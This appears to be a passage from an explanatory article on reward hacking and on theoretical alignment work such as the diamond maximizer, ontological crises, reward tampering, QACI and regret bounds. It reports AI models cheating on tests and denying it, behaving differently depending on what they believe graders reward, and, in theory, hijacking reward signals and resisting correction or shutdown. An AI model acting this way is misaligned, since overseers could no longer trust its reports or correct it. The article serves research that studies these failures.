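*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five leading models all cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks in July, and that most did not admit it when asked. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, an older comparison of 13 models, found reward hacking rates between 0% and 13.9%. The two tests used different tasks, models and definitions, so their results cannot establish a trend.

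The same model can also behave very differently depending on what it has seen. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any work by teammates. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. When such agents later received a new problem and an empty record of teammates' work, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose earlier record had also been empty.

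These agents may have copied the accepted cheat because it showed them what the grader would reward, which would be reward-seeking. But most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, which is easier to explain as imitation. Agents that rarely cheat when working alone may therefore cheat more often in a group.

### Can cheating fall while reward-seeking rises?

A reward-seeking model has no reason to cheat if it expects the grader to detect and penalize it. Better graders could therefore make cheating rarer without changing what the model pursues. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may teach such a model only what graders reward in particular situations. They cite earlier work in which safety training generalized worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

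The promise-breaking experiment shows how this could mislead testers. Among models that believed the grader rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 9% of the time, compared with 24% for the early one. A tester who measured only this condition would conclude that training had made the model more honest. But among models that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, the rate rose from 40% to 87%. If a model assumes that safety testers reward honesty, an ordinary honesty test resembles the first condition.

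Developers can also reduce cheating by fixing or removing training environments that reward bad behaviour and by expanding safety training, both of which Anthropic describes doing in an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Fixing an environment removes the reward for cheating, so it should make both cheating habits and the pursuit of flawed rewards less likely, but a model could still learn to follow a correct grader. Anthropic also reports that its tests before release had not revealed how severe the problem was, and that it has since added tests aimed at this behaviour.

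Gray Swan's low rates are good evidence that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models seldom cheat in its scenarios, but they don't show why. We also still don't know whether reward-seeking has increased in these models, because Højmark and colleagues measured it in early versions of o3 and in two open-weight models. Researchers could repeat the measurement on a current model before and after its safety training. If the training only taught the model what graders want, its cheating rate should rise again when it believes the grader rewards cheating.

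## Could a learned system maximize a formula about the world?

A grader can read all of a language model's output when that output is text, such as a proof or a program. The goal "maximize the amount of diamond" instead assigns values to states of the world, which a program can observe only through cameras and other instruments. An agent that acts in the world may be able to interfere with those instruments.

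The agent also has to predict what its actions will do. A program that sorts by trying every ordering can calculate f for each one. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of obstacles to formalizing good reasoning, points out that an agent cannot call the real environment as a function in this way. The agent is part of the world, so its model of the world has to fit inside that world.

### The diamond-maximizer problem

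Yudkowsky posed the diamond-maximizer problem to separate these difficulties from the difficulty of defining what people value. The task in *diamond maximizer* is to describe a program that would create about as much diamond as any agent physically could. The description is allowed to assume far more computing power than anyone will ever have. The objective is the total time (strictly, the spacetime interval) that carbon atoms spend bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms.

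This formula is close to what people mean by diamond, but it also counts the central atom of neopentane, a gas whose molecules have one carbon atom bonded to four others. Only one in five of neopentane's carbon atoms counts, while nearly all of those in a large diamond do, so a maximizer with limited carbon should still make diamond. The problem remains unsolved even though this specification gap is small.

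The usual starting point is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its sensor data, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run it, but it gives theorists something exact to reason about.

Nobody can simply replace AIXI's reward with a count of diamonds, because of the problem of *ontology identification*. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that only have to predict sensor data, and their inner workings can take any form. One might contain a detailed model of atoms in an unknown format, and another might simulate a civilization whose members predict the data. No general rule extracts the number of carbon atoms from all such programs, so AIXI can maximize only functions of its sensor data. If the function rewards pictures of diamonds, AIXI can build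 a machine that holds pictures in front of its camera.

Suppose the programmers instead allow only hypotheses that describe a universe of atoms in a fixed format. They can then measure diamond with a function that counts carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. If they use the physics of 1900, the atoms are indivisible, and the agent will eventually see experimental results that no ordinary universe of such atoms can explain. Its best remaining hypothesis is a universe of indivisible atoms containing a giant computer that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to maximize diamond in the imaginary universe around that computer. Its function would not count real diamonds, because they consist of protons, neutrons and electrons rather than indivisible atoms.

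*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent reliably achieves a wide range of multi-step goals, anyone can recover an approximate model of the environment from its policy. Capable agents therefore have the necessary knowledge in some form. But the method in the proof recovers the probabilities of moving between states that the researchers can already describe, and it doesn't identify which part of an unfamiliar representation stands for diamonds.

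### When an agent's concepts change

De Blanc (2011) named this problem an "ontological crisis" in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states it uses to model the world. An ontological crisis occurs when the agent adopts a new ontology in which its old goal is no longer well defined.

De Blanc proposes translating states in the new ontology into states in the old one. The original utility function U assigns a utility to every old state, and a function φ maps each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state s is then the average of U over φ(s). De Blanc chooses φ, together with a map in the other direction, so that each model can reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible.

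In his example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five. The best map that his program found in ten runs was approximately this:

| New position | Corresponding old position |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about 50% each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

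The new goal is to stand at position 5, which seems right. This case is easy because the agent's sensors recognize the ends of the corridor. If the original goal had been to stand at position 2, the same map would give new position 2 a utility of 1 and new position 3 a utility of about 0.5. The original goal didn't determine whether the middle of the corridor should be worth half as much.

A diamond maximizer would face such a choice when it learned about neutrons and had to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more than ordinary carbon, still counts as carbon. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It covers only finite-state models and becomes computationally intractable for large ones.

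### Why an agent might take over its reward signal

Programmers can avoid ontological crises by defining the goal in terms of a reward signal, since the signal keeps the same form whatever the agent learns about physics. But the signal is only a proxy for what happens in the world, and controlling the signal may be easier for an agent than making diamonds.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), give agents modelled on AIXI a "delusion box", which stands for any means of rewriting their own sensor data. Let P be the probability that the agent gives to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it does not use the box. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Using the box to show a constant reward of 1 is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most

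P r̄ + (1 − P),

which generously assumes that the agent earns the full reward if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

An agent that averages 0.8 without the box needs to be about 83% sure that the box exists. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to be as sure as necessary.

An agent whose goal is any other function of its observations would use the box too. But an agent that seeks knowledge would not keep using it, because it would learn little from data it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue for these results but do not fully prove them. They also consider an environment that can change the agent's code. In a simplified case, a reward-maximizer has the same best policy as an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code, because it keeps setting its reward to 1 only while its code is intact. Such an agent has to keep paying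 attention to the world, including anyone who might switch it off.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyzes an agent that must learn what its reward means. Michael Cohen describes the paper's main thought experiment on the podcast Hear This Idea. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. The box is right by assumption, so the thought experiment has no specification gap.

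The agent can hypothesize that its reward is the number on the box, or that it is the number the camera reads. All its past data fit both hypotheses. It can test them by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If it then receives a reward of 1, the first hypothesis is wrong, and the agent should keep the card there. No observation can refute the second hypothesis, since every reward arrives through the camera.

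Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 0.8 per step, gives the second hypothesis a probability of 10%, and loses one step's reward if that hypothesis is wrong. The expected loss from the test is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the hypothesis is right, the agent can receive 1 per step instead of 0.8, so the expected gain is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 per step. The test is therefore worthwhile if the agent plans more than 36 steps ahead and can keep control of the camera without losing any reward. This is why Cohen and colleagues discuss short planning horizons as a possible safeguard.

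Their conclusion that such an agent would be dangerous depends on six assumptions. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do, and it rationally weighs the benefits and drawbacks of learning. It has no strong built-in bias against the second hypothesis, and it loses little by testing the two. With enough possible actions, it can probably achieve anything we cannot rule out on theoretical grounds. And it is likely to beat people in a contest for control if winning is possible. Some of these assumptions can fail. For example, Cohen thinks an agent that has only ever seen chess boards would probably be strongly biased towards "reward comes from winning at chess".

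The argument also requires an agent that tries to maximize reward, and Turner denies that training on reward generally produces one. Cohen replies that some tasks can't be done well without trying to maximize reward. If an agent gets 50 attempts at each of many unfamiliar video games, it has to work out what produces reward in each game and then do it. Defenders of Turner's view answer that people also learn to score points in new games without valuing points in general. Similarly, a monk may know that a drug would feel intensely rewarding and refuse it because it would change what he pursues.

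The measurements on o3 partly support Cohen, since later checkpoints acted more on their predictions of what their grader would reward. But following what a grader rewards in short programming tasks is very different from taking control of the grader.

### Utility computed from a model of the world

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes that an agent should first infer a model of the world from its history h of actions and observations, and then calculate utility from the states in the model. For a model q and its possible sequences of internal states z, the utility is

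u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z), summed over z.

An agent gains nothing directly from faking its sensor data, because its model of the world represents the data as fake and predicts no additional diamonds.

Hibbard proves this for one small environment with three yes/no variables. The agent can see two of them, and it gets a utility of 1 whenever its action matches the third. While it watches, it always knows the hidden variable, because that variable equals the value one of the visible variables had a step earlier. The agent can overwrite its observations, but then it would miss random changes, which have a 1% chance of happening at each step. Its guesses would gradually become no better than chance. Since that would lower its utility, it leaves its observations alone. In a deterministic environment, an agent that has already learned an accurate model has no such reason to keep watching.

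The two examples in Hibbard's paper do not prove the general case. Programmers also have to describe what they value before they know what the agent's model will look like. For instance, a utility function might be 1 when John Smith is healthy, and some program then has to find John Smith and his health in whatever model the agent learns. For diamonds, the same difficulty is finding carbon atoms in AIXI's hypotheses. Hibbard makes this search easier by restricting the hypotheses to networks of variables that influence one another, so the program at least has variables to search among.

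Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tampering with the program that calculates reward from tampering with the data it receives. They illustrate the first kind with an agent that can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward program initially rewards rocks and penalizes diamonds. The user corrects it if the agent visits the user's square. The agent can also flip the program's settings by stepping on two other squares. The best behaviour depends on what the agent maximizes:

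| What the agent maximizes | What it does |
|---|---|
| The reward it will receive | Makes the program reward both, then collects rocks and diamonds |
| Reward under the current program, allowing for the effect of later changes on its own actions | Avoids the user and the settings, and collects rocks |
| Reward under the current program, planning as if that program will always guide it | Neither avoids the user nor touches the settings, and collects diamonds |
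| What the user really wants, with the correction as evidence | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

The first agent adds up R(sₜ; Θₜ), where sₜ is the state and Θₜ is the program's settings at time t. At time k, the second and third agents add up R(sₜ; Θₖ) instead, so changing the settings later can increase the total only by changing how the agents act. The third agent also ignores that effect, so it has no reason to resist correction.

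The third agent has no incentive to tamper, assuming that the reward depends only on the state of the world and that the settings affect the world only through the agent's actions. The first assumption can fail if the state leaves out something people care about, and the second can fail if other people can inspect the settings and treat the agent accordingly. The fourth agent's designers have to give it a correct account of how the user's behaviour reflects the user's wishes. If this account is wrong, the agent may ignore valid corrections.

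To address the second kind of tampering, Everitt and colleagues build on Hibbard's idea and calculate reward from the agent's beliefs. Sticking pictures of diamonds on its camera does not make the agent believe it has more diamonds. But the reward program has to interpret the beliefs correctly, even after further training changes how the agent stores them. Such a change can cause an ontological crisis even if the agent learns no new physics. For example, a network might store 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1) and later store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward program that kept the old interpretation would then encourage the opposite behaviour.

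These designs can close the checker gap between what happens in the world and what a sensor reports, if their assumptions hold. Everitt and colleagues state that their analysis concerns only outer alignment and leaves open how to specify a good reward function. They assume an agent that maximizes the function it has, so their results do not show that training would produce such an agent.

### A goal written entirely in mathematics

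Orthogonal, a research organization launched in 2023, pursued a programme called formal-goal alignment. Its researchers planned to first write a goal entirely in mathematics that would lead to good outcomes if pursued, and then build an AI that takes such a goal as input and pursues it. They wanted to avoid goals made from an AI's learned concepts, because those concepts change as the AI learns.

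Orthogonal's researchers chose to identify data instead of diamonds. They considered diamonds a harder target, since a diamond maximizer must identify diamonds under unknown physics. A long enough string of random bits on a computer is almost certainly unique, so a formula can refer to the place in the universe where that string occurs.

Their candidate goal is QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval". Leake and Persson published a mathematical version in 2023. Roughly, it works as follows:

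1. A computer stores a large block of data, the question. A person has a fixed period in which to respond and then stores an answer.
2. The formula considers all universes that a quantum computer could simulate, and gives simpler ones more weight.
3. It looks for the question in these universes. Two other large collections of data, one from before the question and one from after it, help to identify the right place. They might include the AI's code and a copy of Wikipedia.
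4. The formula replaces the question with a different one of the same length. To do this, it uses one program that splits the state of the universe into the question and everything else, and another that puts the parts back together.
5. It follows the altered universe forward to the person's answer. A signature on the answer prevents other data from passing as the answer.
6. The new question asks for a good way to score the AI's possible actions. The answer is a mathematical expression, which may call the whole procedure again with further questions. The person can therefore hand over unfinished work to another imagined period, and so on for as long as necessary.

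If the formula combines scores by averaging, the final expression is, in simplified notation,

Score(a) = Σₕ w(h) Σᵤ p(u | h) u(a).

Here a is an action and h is a hypothesis about which universe this is and where the data are in it. The weight w(h) is larger for hypotheses that are simpler and fit the data better. Each u is a scoring function the person might return, and p(u | h) is its share of the answers under h. The AI's task is to output an action with a high expected score.

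The result depends on whether the formula picks out the right place. Suppose the correct hypothesis has a weight of 0.7 and a wrong one, perhaps describing a simulation that someone built to mislead the AI, has a weight of 0.3. If the correct hypothesis scores actions A and B at 0.9 and 0.5, and the wrong one scores them at 0.1 and 0.9, then A has the higher weighted average, 0.66 to 0.62. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, B has the higher average, 0.66 to 0.58.

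Nobody could calculate this expression for the real universe. *The formal goal is a pointer* (2024) argues that a very capable AI wouldn't need to, because it could work out what the expression refers to without simulating anything, much as mathematicians can prove facts about numbers too large to write down. A reader commenting on the article asked what would happen if the person who answers the questions had bad values, or if the AI made a catastrophic mistake before it understood the goal. The author thought that most people would agree on nearly the same values if they were rational enough, but was only 60% confident of this.

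Leake and Persson left several components unfinished. For instance, the signature must be feasible for people to compute but infeasible for the AI. Leake and Persson suggest that people might use a quantum computer while the AI has only ordinary ones. The second part of the plan made less progress. Another reader of the 2024 article explained that research on QACI looks for a safe goal, but not for a way to make an AI pursue it robustly. The article's author had no idea how Leake planned to train such an AI. No one has publicly demonstrated a system that takes QACI as its goal.

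### Can anyone build an AI that takes such a goal as input?

An exhaustive search program can already maximize a formula when the problem is small. But no program can evaluate QACI or the future amount of diamond for each possible action, so an AI would have to estimate them. The only known way to make a system that estimates well in the real world is to train it.

Yudkowsky's argument applies here, since even a system trained hard on an exact loss may not keep pursuing it in new situations. An AI trained to make diamonds might do so in the situations it was trained in but pursue other things elsewhere. The problem is worse for QACI because developers cannot compute the correct score of even a single action, so they have no exact loss to train on. They would have to train on a proxy and hope that the AI comes to pursue the formula.

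Turner objects to building maximizers at all. An agent that maximizes an evaluator's score has a reason to look for plans that the evaluator overrates. If an evaluator scores a million plans, and its only mistake is to give ten worthless plans the highest scores, a maximizer is certain to choose a worthless plan, while an agent that picks at random from the top 1% has a 0.1% chance of doing so. Jessica Taylor proposed agents of this second kind, called quantilizers. If the original plans come from a trusted source, such as a model of what people would do, picking from the top 1% is guaranteed to increase the expected harm by at most a factor of 100. However, a quantilizer seldom finds plans much better than the best 1% of what its source would produce.

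Turner suggests using rewards to train an agent that cares about diamonds directly. Fooling an evaluator would not get this agent any diamonds, so it would have no reason to try. Researchers at MIRI reply that training focused on diamonds would not produce a very intelligent agent. Training that required intelligence would also reward other aims, such as understanding the world, and the agent might come to value glittering objects or being close to diamonds. It would be hard to predict which of these values would remain once the agent reflected on them and resolved conflicts between them.

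They add that an agent that makes a fair amount of diamond while spending most of its resources on other things would not solve the problem, because the purpose is to learn how to make a mind pursue a chosen goal. Sceptics respond that nobody has demonstrated a real-world system that robustly maximizes any fixed utility function, so such systems may not be practical. Both sides accept that ordinary training is unlikely to produce an exact maximizer, but they disagree about whether a useful and safe AI needs to be one.

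### Agents with provable regret bounds

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic programme takes a different route to the second half of Orthogonal's plan. Kosoy tries to define learning agents whose regret has a provable upper limit, rather than training a system and hoping that it pursues the goal. Guarantees of this kind, such as PAC bounds, already exist for simple environments, but two of their usual assumptions fail in the real world.

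The first is that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Suppose one of two doors leads to a reward of 1 forever, the other destroys the agent, and the agent cannot tell which is which. Any policy then has an expected regret of at least one half in one of the two possible worlds. In 2019, Kosoy proved a regret bound for agents that can occasionally let an advisor choose the action. The advisor must avoid ruinous actions and sometimes choose a best one. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and an agent with finitely many hypotheses about them.

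The second is that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the world exactly, which is impossible if the world is larger than the agent. Kosoy and Alexander Appel therefore developed infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis may be a whole set C of probability distributions. It could state, for example, that every second observation follows a known rule and leave the others completely open. The agent aims for the value

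max min E[U], with the maximum over policies and the minimum over distributions in C,

which is the best result it can guarantee if everything the hypothesis leaves open turns out as badly as possible.

In 2024, Kosoy proved regret bounds of this kind for problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options. In 2025, Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to reinforcement learning in environments small enough to write out as a table. The bounds limit how much an agent loses while learning, but these results do not address whether a computer could run the algorithms fast enough to be useful.

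Kosoy has also proposed a way to state goals about the world by making utility depend on which computations the universe is running. This could avoid some ontological crises, because a computation is the same whether atoms or quantum fields carry it out. However, the proposal only defines a goal, and the regret bounds above do not cover an agent that learns the physics of an unknown universe and maximizes the amount of diamond in it. These bounds also apply only to fully specified algorithms. If developers trained a neural network to imitate such an algorithm, they would need a separate proof that the network had learned it.
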